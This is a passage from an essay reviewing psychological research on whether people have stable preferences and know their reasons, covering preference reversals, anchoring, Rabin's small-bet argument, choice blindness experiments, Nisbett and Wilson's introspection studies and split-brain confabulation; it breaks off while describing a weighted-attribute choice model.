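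Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman concluded in 1990 that most people who reverse their preferences do so because they put too high a price on the long shot, although the reversal can look like another case of circular preferences. When someone has to name an amount of money, she focuses on the 16 dollars, whereas when she chooses, she thinks more about the chance of winning. So Regenwetter and colleagues can be right that people's choices are transitive. But a person still has one ranking when she chooses and another when she sets a price, which is nearly as bad as circular preferences for anyone who wants to know what she values.

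Slovic and others inferred that people often construct their preferences while answering. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found in 2003 that the starting point can be arbitrary. They asked business students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers and say whether they would pay that many dollars for various goods. The students then stated the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered about 56 dollars on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about 16.

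Yet almost all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a computer mouse, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness. The first number influences the first price, and people then set the other prices in sensible proportion to that price. High consistency scores are therefore limited evidence that people had the preferences before the experiment. A participant in the Dutch experiment could have settled on an attitude to risk more or less by accident in the first round, followed it for the other 24, and earned an excellent score without having had that preference beforehand.

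In later experiments, reported in 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found that anchors had very weak effects on the prices of common goods and none on the prices of lotteries, so the gap between 16 and 56 dollars is probably not typical. Preference reversals are better established than anchoring effects.

### Refusing a small bet

In expected utility theory, people are cautious about money because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that this can't explain caution over small bets. *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours* gives the example of a man called Neville, who refuses to toss a coin to win $55 or lose $50, and would do so at any wealth below $20,000. Many people would probably do the same.

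Let $m(x)$ be what one more dollar is worth to Neville when he has $x$ dollars. If he refuses the bet, the 55 dollars he might win are together worth no more to him than the 50 he might lose. Since later dollars are worth less than earlier ones,

$$55\,m(x+55) \le 50\,m(x-50), \quad\text{so}\quad m(x+55) \le \tfrac{10}{11}\,m(x-50).$$

The two amounts of wealth are 105 dollars apart, so each time Neville becomes 105 dollars richer, the value of a further dollar falls by at least an eleventh. Suppose that he has 15,000 dollars and a dollar is worth 1 unit to him. The next 5,040 dollars, or 48 steps, are then worth at most

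$$105\left(1 + \tfrac{10}{11} + \dots + \left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^{47}\right) \approx 1143.$$

Going downwards, each dollar is worth more than the last, so losing 1,500 dollars costs him at least

$$105\left(1 + \tfrac{11}{10} + \dots + \left(\tfrac{11}{10}\right)^{13}\right) \approx 2937.$$

Each dollar beyond the first 5,040 is worth less than 0.012 to Neville, so he would need about 149,000 more of them to make up the difference. He should therefore refuse a coin toss that would win him 150,000 dollars or lose him 1,500. Almost no one who refuses the small bet would refuse this one.

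Readers of the essay suggested other reasons for refusing the small bet. Neville may suspect a trick, think the bet isn't worth the trouble, or expect to blame himself if he loses. One reader compared Rabin's argument to rejecting Newton's mechanics for everyday purposes because it fails near the speed of light. But an expected utility maximiser has one utility function for all amounts of money, so she can't have one attitude to small bets and another to large ones.

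Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory gives a simpler explanation, in which people judge gains and losses from where they are now and feel losses more strongly. If Neville feels a loss twice as much as a gain of the same size, the small bet sets a gain of 55 against a loss that feels like 100, and he refuses. The large bet sets 150,000 against 3,000, and he accepts. On this account, Neville has ordinary wants, since he likes winning money and hates losing it, but he doesn't have a fixed value for each level of wealth.

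### How each version of the self-model fares

If people think they literally maximise expected utility, they are far wrong. Rabin's argument shows that a utility function fitted to someone's small bets can predict her large ones very badly. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defends the theory against many supposed counterexamples, but admits that some failures are harder to explain away. For example, a woman is offered 100 pounds to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. She wants the money, and the answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic she already accepts, yet she says nothing. Similarly, people go to the shop to buy soap and come home without it.

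All of this is compatible with the more modest view that beliefs and desires together cause actions. A woman who forgets the soap still wanted it and believed that the shop sold it. Someone who prices the long shot highly is thinking about the 16 dollars, and someone who refuses Neville's bet doesn't want to lose 50. Only the anchored prices are a real difficulty for this view. A student who offered 56 dollars for a keyboard would probably have explained that he needed one, and that may well have been true, but his social security number would account for part of the price and he wouldn't have mentioned it.

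The evidence on stable values is mixed. People's rankings look much more stable than the amounts they attach to things. The students with high and low numbers disagreed about how much a fine wine was worth, but agreed that it was worth more than an ordinary one. Unstable amounts are a serious problem for an economist who needs them, but less of a problem for most people's view of themselves, because few would claim to have known all along that a keyboard was worth exactly 56 dollars to them. People do claim to know which of two things they prefer, and the experiments on reversals show that even this can depend on the question when the options are nearly equal.

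Nearly all of this evidence comes from single sessions involving gambles or gadgets. People who say they have values are usually thinking of their families, their work or their politics, over much longer periods. Consistent choices between coloured accounts and inconsistent prices for keyboards are therefore both weak evidence about whether such values exist.

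## Whether people notice when their choice is swapped

Researchers can test the reasons people give for a choice by handing them the option they turned down, as though they had picked it, and asking why they picked it. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden began these experiments on choice blindness, and a reader cited them in defence of Bostock's essay. If participants miss the swap and explain the choice anyway, they can sincerely describe wants that had nothing to do with what they chose. But newer experiments suggest that many participants notice the swap and keep quiet.

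### The swapped faces

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After a participant pointed to one, the experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one over. On some trials he asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. For three of the pairs, he had hidden a picture of the other face behind each photograph. He slid the hidden card over and covered the original with his sleeve, so the participant explained the choice while looking at the face they had rejected.

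Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. The experimenters also used two sets of faces, and independent raters had judged the faces in one set to be more alike than those in the other. Two people noticed the trick because the experimenter performed it badly, and excluding them left 118 people and 354 swaps.

Participants showed some sign of noticing 46 of the swaps, or 13%, when they happened. Even those who had unlimited time and saw the less similar faces noticed no more than 27%. After the session, the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions and finally explained the trick. Anyone who then said they had noticed something like it could point out the pictures they thought were wrong. When every form of detection was counted, participants noticed at most 26% of the swaps. Someone who has caught one swap starts watching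 for others, so Johansson and colleagues also calculated the figure without the swaps that came after a person's first detection, and it was lower.

Before explaining the trick, the experimenters asked participants who had voiced no suspicion whether they would notice if someone secretly switched the faces in a hypothetical study. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% thought they would. Anyone who had noticed a swap but kept quiet could easily have mentioned it then. Many were surprised to learn what had happened, and some could hardly believe it.

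### Comparing the reasons

Three raters compared the explanations people gave after a swap with explanations of real choices, without knowing which were which. People were no more likely to laugh or be unable to give a reason after a swap. The raters also scored how emotional, specific and certain the explanations were, and found no difference. People questioned their own motives slightly more often after a swap, but in only 5% of cases.

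This evidence is weaker than it first appears because the explanations were short. They averaged 33 characters after a real choice and 38 after a swap, about the length of "She has a nice smile and pretty eyes". A remark like that would fit many of the faces and gives a rater little information to judge by.

The most revealing explanations fit only one of the two faces. Some participants named a feature that only the woman in the photo they were now holding had, which can't have been the reason for their original choice. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman might say that he chose her for her dark hair. Johansson's (2006) doctoral thesis gives the example of earrings that only the rejected woman was wearing. Other participants named a feature that only the woman they had originally chosen had. For example, they said they chose her because she smiled, while looking at a photo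 of a solemn face. They seem to have been giving their original reason without remarking that it didn't fit the photo.

Johansson and colleagues suggest, as a radical reading, that confabulation might be the norm and that we need an argument for believing an explanation is truthful. But the comparison can't establish this, because when someone really did choose a dark-haired woman and says he chose her for her hair, no rater can tell whether her hair influenced him. The experiment shows that people can give a convincing reason that played no part in their choice, but not how often they do so when nobody is tricking them.

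### Jam, tea and political opinions

In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) repeated the test on 180 shoppers at a supermarket in Lund. Each shopper tasted two jams and smelled two teas, and the experimenters swapped either the jam or the tea. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a different product in each half, so the experimenters could make the swap by turning the jar over while putting the lid back on. After choosing, shoppers tasted or smelled their supposed favourite again and explained why they preferred it.

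| | Jam | Tea |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed at once | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Claimed at the end to have noticed | 6.2% | 6.9% |
| Said only that the sample seemed different, such as stronger or sweeter | 12.4% | 11.5% |
| Total | 33.3% | 32.2% |

Shoppers noticed no more than half of the swaps even between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, or between teas that smelled of mango and of Pernod. Those who noticed nothing were as confident in their choice as shoppers whose choice had not been swapped, at about 8 on a scale of 10.

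Half of the shoppers were promised the product they chose as a gift, which Hall and colleagues thought would make them more attentive. For tea, however, these shoppers detected only 19.6% of the swaps, compared with 46.3% among the rest. For jam, the promise made no difference. Perhaps people don't like to complain about a gift, but then the jam result is hard to explain.

People can also fail to notice when their stated opinions are reversed, even though opinions seem easier to remember than the taste of an unfamiliar jam. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies, then used a magic trick to reverse two of each person's answers. They found that 69% of participants missed at least one reversal. Participants often argued coherently for the opposite of the view they had stated moments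 earlier.

*Choice Blindness*, the Lund laboratory's summary of its own research, reports that the method also strongly influenced voting intentions a week before Sweden's 2010 election, in a study published in 2013. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found no such effect in Argentina, but people were less confident in the swapped answers than in their real ones, even when they hadn't detected the swap. They may have registered something about the swap without reporting it.

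### Noticing and keeping quiet

The early experiments relied largely on participants to report swaps, and people who notice a swap may have reasons not to say so. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments that looked for swaps people noticed but didn't report. In the first, 41 people saw 30 pairs of colour photographs and picked the one in each pair that they thought had scored higher in a photography contest. On eight trials, a computer then showed them the photograph they had not picked. They looked at it for five seconds, while the experimenters measured their pupils, and then explained their choice. At the end, the experimenters revealed that there had been swaps and asked participants to find the swapped pairs on a sheet of all 30. The second experiment did the same with 23 people and black-and-white photographs of women's faces.

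| | Colour photographs (328 swaps) | Faces (184 swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported at once | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Picked out afterwards | 84.5% | 43.5% |
| Reported at once or picked out afterwards | 92.1% | 71.7% |
| Neither | 7.0% | 26.1% |

Ambiguous remarks account for the few remaining swaps.

In the first experiment, ten people never mentioned a swap while explaining their choices. All ten said afterwards that they had noticed, and on average they picked out 6.7 of the eight swapped pairs. Nine had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants who had reported some swaps but not others often said they thought they had pressed the wrong key. One participant was audibly surprised by the first two swaps while the pictures were on the screen, but then explained the choices as if they were real.

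The memory test has a weakness, which Grassi and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a woman noticed nothing during the experiment. When she looks at the sheet, she sees a lighthouse and a harbour, likes the lighthouse better, and remembers talking about the harbour. She could work out that the computer had swapped them, and it would then look as if she had noticed the swap at the time.

This can't be the main explanation for the results with the colour photographs, because most people mentioned the swaps before the experimenters revealed them. When the experimenters asked whether anything about the experiment had seemed special, 30 of the 41 said that some pictures were not the ones they had chosen. Seven gave no recorded answer, and four didn't mention the swaps, though three of those four had already reported at least one during the task.

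The case is weaker for faces. Only 11 of the 20 people who answered the same question mentioned the swaps, and participants were much worse at finding the swapped pairs on the sheet. But people also forget faces. They picked out only 52.7% of the swaps they had noticed and reported aloud.

A rough calculation can allow for forgetting. Suppose people pick out swaps they noticed silently as often as swaps they reported, and pick out swaps they missed only as often as they wrongly pick a pair that nobody swapped. Then

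$$\text{share of silent swaps noticed} = \frac{s - f}{r - f}$$

where $s$ is the share of silent swaps they picked out, $r$ is the share of reported swaps they picked out, and $f$ is the rate of wrong picks. This gives

$$\frac{0.833 - 0.033}{0.865 - 0.033} = 0.96 \text{ for photographs} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.294 - 0.087}{0.527 - 0.087} = 0.47 \text{ for faces.}$$

On these assumptions, people noticed nearly all of the photograph swaps they did not mention, but only about half of the face swaps they did not mention. The true shares would be higher if saying something aloud makes it easier to remember, and lower if people worked out some of the swaps from the sheet. Either way, some people probably missed swaps of faces, which the original experiment used.

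Pupils widen when something surprises people, and in both experiments they were wider after a swap than after an ordinary choice, even when the participant said nothing. For swaps that people neither reported nor picked out later, the difference was statistically significant with faces but not with photographs, for which Grassi and colleagues had only 16 usable recordings from 11 people. They write in their abstract that pupils widened on all swapped trials, reported or not, but their data are less clear.

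Wide pupils don't prove that a person knew about the swap, since her brain may have registered that something was wrong without her becoming aware of it. In 2023, Philip Pärnamets and colleagues had also found wider pupils when people didn't report a swap, and attributed this to mental effort. The answers people gave before the debriefing are better evidence of awareness.

### Repeated swaps and missing sleight of hand

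People reported 56.4% of the swaps at once, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the 13% in the 2005 experiment, because participants saw eight swaps instead of three and became more likely to speak up as the swaps went on. Some mentioned a swap only when it had happened twice and they felt sure. At the first photograph swap, only ten of the 41 participants said anything, although 31 picked it out later.

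The computer experiment also involved no sleight of hand. When a computer shows the wrong picture, a participant can easily suppose that she pressed the wrong key or that the program has a fault. A photograph on a table can't turn into a different one, so a participant in the 2005 experiment was more likely to blame her own memory, or to feel that speaking up would mean accusing the experimenter of cheating. Grassi and colleagues accept that people's reasons for silence may differ between the two settings, but see no reason why covert detection should happen only on computers. Their view is plausible, but it doesn't tell us how many participants in the 2005 experiment knew they were holding the wrong photograph.

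Running the experiment on a computer doesn't by itself make swaps obvious. Before the card trick, the Lund researchers had run several computer versions, using a coloured flash across the screen to hide the swap. Participants detected 19% of the swaps between abstract patterns, 32% of those between women's faces and 37% of those between men's faces.

In an online experiment, *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* found that people still accepted options they had not chosen after the experimenters had told them to watch for false feedback. Johansson and colleagues had thought that most participants would catch the swaps immediately if told to look for them. If people had merely been keeping quiet, the instruction should have removed most of the effect. Politeness can't explain this result, so covert detection can't fully explain choice blindness.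 In a doctoral thesis on the subject, Gabriel Vogel concludes that choice blindness can arise without any deception.

### Doubting the experimenter or oneself

A participant who feels that a picture isn't the one she chose has to decide whether she or the experimenter made the mistake. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) tested whether people report more swaps when they have less faith in the experimenter. In their first experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a computer, which swapped their choices on trials 7, 10 and 14. The students explained each choice by clicking a button such as "Eyes" or "Mouth", and another button was labelled "I chose the other card".

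Between trials 8 and 9, a fake Windows error stopped the program for two of the three groups. An actor posing as an experimenter came to fix it. He seemed to know what he was doing with one group and admitted that he didn't with the other. The third group saw no error. The table shows how many people in each group clicked the button to report the swap.

| Swap | Competent experimenter | No error | Incompetent experimenter |
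|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 7, before the error | 15% | 13% | 11% |
| Trial 10 | 11% | 13% | 44% |
| Trial 14 | 15% | 29% | 30% |

The groups differed significantly only on trial 10. In a second experiment, the actor posed as another participant and told 41 students in the waiting room either good or bad things about the laboratory. On the first swap, 25% of those who had heard bad things reported it and none of the others did, but by the third swap the two groups reported at almost the same rate. A third experiment, with 442 people online, used only a welcome message that made the researchers sound more or less experienced. It again raised reporting on the first swap but not on the later ones.

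In the last two experiments, people who doubted the researchers also reported slightly more swaps that had not happened. Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a noisy error signal, and that people report a swap only if the signal is strong enough. They suggest that doubts about the researchers lower this threshold.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why she might be right to say nothing. Suppose a woman gets the feeling that a picture isn't hers on 60% of swaps, and also on 5% of ordinary trials because she is bad at remembering faces. If she thinks experimenters hand over the wrong picture once in a thousand trials, then when she gets the feeling,

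$$P(\text{swap} \mid \text{feeling}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.6}{0.001 \times 0.6 + 0.999 \times 0.05} = 0.012.$$

She should conclude that she misremembered. But if she thinks swaps happen once in ten trials, the probability that her choice was swapped is 0.57, and she has good reason to speak up.

In the first case, the woman has noticed something but reasonably dismissed it. She isn't covertly detecting the swap, because she doesn't believe there was one, but calling her blind to her choice would also be misleading. Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider found something similar with a brain–computer interface. During choice blindness, participants' brains kept tracking their original decision, but false external cues had more influence on what people reported.

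*Depolarizing American voters*, a study of political opinions, offers much the same explanation. In its first experiment, the researchers used a magic trick to alter people's answers to a paper survey, and participants corrected only 12% of the changes. In the second, where the method was far less like a magic trick, they corrected 41%. Someone who sees unexpected answers on her own survey may reason that either these are her opinions or she made several large mistakes, and such mistakes seem unlikely. The two experiments also differed in other ways, such as the number of changes and whether people explained themselves in speech or in writing.

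Studies have mostly failed to find that compliant people report fewer swaps, a pattern we might expect if people kept quiet mainly out of politeness. Marchant and colleagues say that measures of compliance and of the wish to make a good impression have consistently failed to explain choice blindness, while Grassi and colleagues call the results mixed.

### Inventing a reason and confabulating one

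Discussions of these experiments often don't distinguish the claim that people don't notice a swap from the claim that they readily give reasons for something they didn't choose. Either could be true without the other. The table shows what an explanation that fits only one of the two pictures means in each case.

| | Her reason fits only the picture in front of her | Her reason fits only the picture she chose |
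|---|---|---|
| She didn't notice the swap | Confabulation | Perhaps her real reason, though she is looking at the wrong picture |
| She noticed and kept quiet | A knowing invention, or a change of mind | Perhaps her real reason, which she may be giving on purpose |

Of the ten people who said nothing about the swaps during the photograph experiment, eight said afterwards that they had given reasons for the pictures on the screen. They knew they hadn't chosen those pictures but thought the experimenters wanted an explanation anyway. Grassi and colleagues say these people confabulated, but someone who confabulates believes what she says. They were more like the debaters who argued for a side that the organisers had picked.

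This also makes the remarks about dark hair and earrings harder to interpret. They are confabulations only if the speakers missed the swap, and we can't tell from the remarks whether they did. The answers to the hypothetical question suggest that most of the silent participants in 2005 were unaware of it. So the experiment probably recorded some confabulation, but we can't infer how much from the number of such remarks.

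The second claim is better supported than the first, since even people who know they didn't choose a picture can readily give reasons for choosing it. A fluent, confident explanation is therefore little evidence that the stated reason is the real one.

But people don't always adapt their reasons to what they see. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, tested 100 people, who detected no more than 37.2% of the swaps. When people missed a swap, 62% of their explanations still matched their original preferences and only 20% implied a significant change. For example, someone who had chosen the safer of two investments might miss the swap but still know that she wanted low risk, and give that as her reason while looking at the riskier one.

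### Whether preferences change after a swap

In a 2014 paper from the Lund laboratory, Johansson, Hall and three colleagues reported that people who were given a face they had rejected tended to prefer it when they chose again. This matters for the dispute about whether choosing changes what people want, because Chen and Risen's objection to the free-choice paradigm doesn't easily explain it. If a person's preferences stayed the same, she should tend to choose her original face again. Some people will switch anyway because they like both faces about equally, so the result should be compared with choices between pairs that nobody swapped.

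In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues reported that false beliefs about one's own answers, together with confabulation, can lastingly change political attitudes. Other studies have been less successful. Grassi and colleagues list the Argentine study and *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) as exceptions.

When preferences change, the cause may not be a false belief about what one chose. Several participants in the photograph experiment said the two pictures were very similar, and one called the decision fifty-fifty. When the computer showed such a person the other picture, she may have noticed, looked at it again and decided it was just as good. The philosophers Lisa Bortolotti and Ema Sullivan-Bissett have suggested that participants in these experiments change their choice rather than being blind to it.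 People who spend time thinking of a picture's good points may also come to like it more, as may happen when people write essays against their own opinion.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving people a memory test like the one for photographs and then asking them to choose again. If a false belief about the first choice causes the change, preferences should shift mainly in people who can't pick out the swap.

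### What the explanations of the self-model can use

To notice a swap, a person has to remember which picture she chose, but she needn't know why she chose it. She might remember picking the lighthouse and be wrong about what attracted her to it. So when Grassi and colleagues conclude that people are less introspectively blind than earlier researchers thought, they are right about people's knowledge of what they chose, but their results provide little evidence about whether people know their reasons. Carruthers, who thinks people know their own attitudes only by interpretation, can accept covert detection because he allows that people have direct access to what they see.

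One result suggests that people can know more about a choice if they attend to it. According to Marchant and colleagues, Claire Petitmengin and others found in 2013 that participants detected 80% of swaps when they had an interview designed to draw out how they had chosen, and 33% when they did not. But the interview may simply have helped them remember the face.

Bem's and Bostock's views fit best when a participant misses the swap and explains the choice as her own. She is in almost the same position as an onlooker, who sees a woman holding a photograph, assumes she chose it, and works out what she must have liked about it. Voters who accept altered survey answers may be inferring their opinions in the same way, as Bem's theory describes. Johansson draws a similar conclusion from the experiments in his thesis, arguing that they challenge the assumption that beliefs and desires are entities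 in the brain. He thinks they fit better with Dennett's intentional stance, which people take towards themselves as well as others. But a participant who noticed the swap and played along wasn't interpreting herself.

Cushman's account requires people to adopt the reasons they invent, but the eight people who knowingly made up reasons show that people can invent a reason without believing it. If preferences do follow a false choice, they change in the way he describes, though people can learn something useful from an instinct to avoid snakes but not from a swapped photograph. Cushman could reply that such tricks are rare outside laboratories.

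The answers of those same eight people fit the view that explanations are for other people. When an experimenter asked for a reason, they gave an acceptable one, much as Kurzban's press secretary would. But they didn't deceive themselves to do it, so their answers don't support von Hippel and Trivers.

Wentworth and Lorell treat reward as evidence about values, and their view can explain some of the jam results without assuming that people are blind to their own values. A shopper who tastes the wrong jam and enjoys it has evidence that she likes it, and if she rated the two jams about the same, she has little reason to object. As this explanation would suggest, shoppers had rated the two jams further apart in the pairs where they detected the swap, but they had not rated the two teas further apart in the pairs where they detected it.

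For anyone who thinks the self-model is roughly true, it matters most whether people miss swaps when they care about the choice. In the photograph experiments, people were more likely to report a swap when they had been confident in their decision. Grassi and colleagues also cite studies in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85% of the swaps, and people answering questions about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, detected almost all. Rieznik and colleagues found that some political opinions were easy to manipulate and others very hard, depending on how confident people were and how strongly they agreed.

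*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports no such effect. A chance to win shopping coupons also made no difference in the photograph experiment, perhaps because nearly everyone was already trying hard. The 2012 survey is the hardest result to reconcile with this view, because it covered moral principles and people still argued for the opposite of what they had written. But answering a survey question doesn't show that someone cares much about it. A person who had barely considered government surveillance might miss a reversed answer about it, but notice at once if an answer were changed to say that she didn't love her children.

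## Whether people know the reasons for their choices

People who notice that their choice was swapped may still not know why they chose as they did. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) claimed that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices and judgements. They argued that people explain their actions by working out what would plausibly lead someone to act that way, using theories of behaviour shared by those around them.

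For example, a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, and used his own memory only to check that his worst enemies weren't there. His answer may well be right, just as he would be right about why he dislikes a stranger who hits him. But on their view, he is right because his general theory happens to fit his case, and an onlooker with the same theory could explain his feelings equally well.

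In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called *Telling More Than We Can Know* perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies, but they knew of no research programme that was continuing its work.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In the best-known of Nisbett and Wilson's own studies, 52 passers-by in a shop looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, said which was the best quality, and explained their choice. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have affected them, nearly everyone said no. A shopper who says she preferred one pair for its knit can't be right, because all four had the same knit.

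Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. They admit that some shoppers may have denied it to avoid looking silly.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Those who had learned "ocean–moon", for instance, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said their mother used Tide, or they liked the box. Some of these explanations may have been correct, because about half of the students who gave an expected answer would have given it without the cue.

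People also reported influences that weren't there. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, but this made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson chose most of these situations because they expected people to be wrong about them, so the studies can't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. But the two psychologists were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect.

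### What the observers guessed

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people's wrong explanations come from shared theories about causes. Their evidence is that people who only heard about an experiment made much the same mistakes as those who took part. They didn't test this with the stockings, but they had such observers for several other studies. The most detailed comparison comes from an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, in which women read the file of someone applying for a job as a counsellor. The file varied in whether it described the applicant as attractive, as having excellent grades, as having spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and as having been in a serious car accident. Some participants also expected to meet her. The women rated the applicant in four ways and said how each of the five factors had affected each rating. Observers, who saw no file, guessed how such factors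 would affect their own ratings.

| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of participants' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants and observers were both right about intelligence, because it is common knowledge that good grades are a reason to think someone intelligent, but both were wrong about the other judgements. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct explanation is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

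This is a good standard, but the experiment was a poor way to apply it. Each correlation in the table is based on only five data points, one for each factor, so a correlation of −0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.8.

In a 1978 reply, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued that a participant who had read one version of the file could not compare her reaction with the one she would have had to another version, although the experimenters had measured this difference. They also pointed out that agreement between participants and observers doesn't show that both reached their answers in the same way. For example, two people can agree that a room is cold when one has felt the air and the other has read the thermometer.

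Averages can also hide what individuals know. Suppose good looks make half of the participants like an applicant 2 points more and the other half 2 points less, and every participant correctly reports how looks affected them. The average effect and the average reported effect are both zero. An observer who guesses that looks make no difference will match both averages but be wrong about every participant. Smith and Miller reanalysed the data from the job applicant experiment and found clear signs that participants had some access to their reasons.

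### Whether position was the reason

The researchers in the stocking study may also have asked the wrong question. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014) that researchers have often used weak tests of awareness. In a good test, researchers should question people soon after they choose, use a measure sensitive enough to detect what they know, and ask about something that guided the choice. Newell and Shanks doubt that position directly guided the choice of stockings, because shoppers probably looked at the pairs one after another and compared their quality.

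This could produce the result if a woman starts on the left and keeps the pair she prefers each time she compares two. Because the pairs are identical, tiny differences in the light or in how she holds them would decide each comparison, so each pair would have an even chance of being kept.

| Pair, from the left | What has to happen | Probability of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| First | Wins three comparisons | 1/8 |
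| Second | Wins three comparisons | 1/8 |
| Third | Wins two comparisons | 1/4 |
| Fourth | Wins one comparison | 1/2 |

A shopper choosing among identical pairs of stockings may be four times as likely to choose the right-most pair as the left-most, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson found, though she has no preference for things on the right or for things she sees last. If she says that the last pair looked sheerer, she may be accurately describing what she noticed and what decided her choice. She is wrong if she thinks that the pair was sheerer, or that she would have been as likely to choose it if it had been at the other end of the table, but she knows what she was weighing.

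*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking study, argues more generally that critics of introspection have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A woman might know from introspection that she compared the pairs by how sheer they looked, but not why one pair looked sheerer.

This distinction is fair, but it limits how much self-knowledge people can claim. Shoppers who explain a purchase usually mean to say what made them choose that item over the others, and they would be surprised to learn that they would have chosen differently if the items on the table had been rearranged.

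Newell and Shanks reviewed several other areas of research and concluded that psychologists had greatly exaggerated unconscious influences. Some commentators objected that a person may know what influenced her without having been conscious of it when she decided. In response, Newell and Shanks rejected the assumption that decisions are unconscious until somebody proves otherwise. According to Dewey's review, *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, their 2023 book *Open Minded* also argues that much of the evidence for unconscious influences fails to replicate.

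### The chicken claw and the snow shovel

In one famous case, a man talking about his choice apparently had no access to the reason for it. Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Each half receives what the eyes see on the opposite side and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left half controls speech.

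In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenage patient known as P.S. They showed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asked him to point to related pictures on the table. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which gave this answer, could see the shovel he was pointing at but had apparently not seen the snow.

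Gazzaniga later called the system that produced this explanation the "interpreter". He argued that everyone has one in their left hemisphere, and that it constantly makes up a coherent story about what the person is doing. The interpreter resembles the side module in Alexander's robot. P.S. gave a reason that would have occurred to any onlooker who had seen the claw but not the snow, when he could have said that he didn't know why he had pointed to the shovel.

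The evidence comes from very few people. The shovel story is about one boy, P.S., and most of the other well-known examples come from two other patients, J.W. and V.P. All three had had epilepsy for years, so their brains may have been unusual before the operation. P.S. could also understand a good deal of language with his right hemisphere, which is rare, and within a few years he began to name things shown only to that hemisphere.

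Later research has made the division between the hemispheres look less complete. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues described two patients who could report whether an object had appeared on either side of their vision, and roughly where, equally well by speaking or with either hand. But they couldn't compare objects on opposite sides. The researchers concluded that the operation had split perception without creating two separate conscious minds. Others suspect that the hemispheres were still exchanging limited information, for example through small movements or connections deeper in the brain. New patients are scarce because surgeons now seldom do the full operation.

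This doesn't make the chicken shed a better explanation of why P.S. chose the shovel, but it does make it harder to be sure that his left hemisphere had no information about the snow. Even if it had none, he had lost a connection that other people have. His case shows that a person can fill a gap in his self-knowledge without noticing, much as people apparently do when they explain a choice that someone has secretly swapped, but it can't show how often such gaps occur in undamaged brains.

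### Comparing reported weights with real ones

To find out how often people are right about the reasons for their choices, researchers need to know the real reasons. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, estimated these from 100 choices by each participant, either between two homes to rent or between two films. A table described the options by nine attributes, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and traffic nearby. Participants then rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

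The method assumes that a person gives each attribute a weight, $w$, and scores a home by multiplying each weight by how well the home does on that attribute, $x$:

$$V = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_9x_9$$

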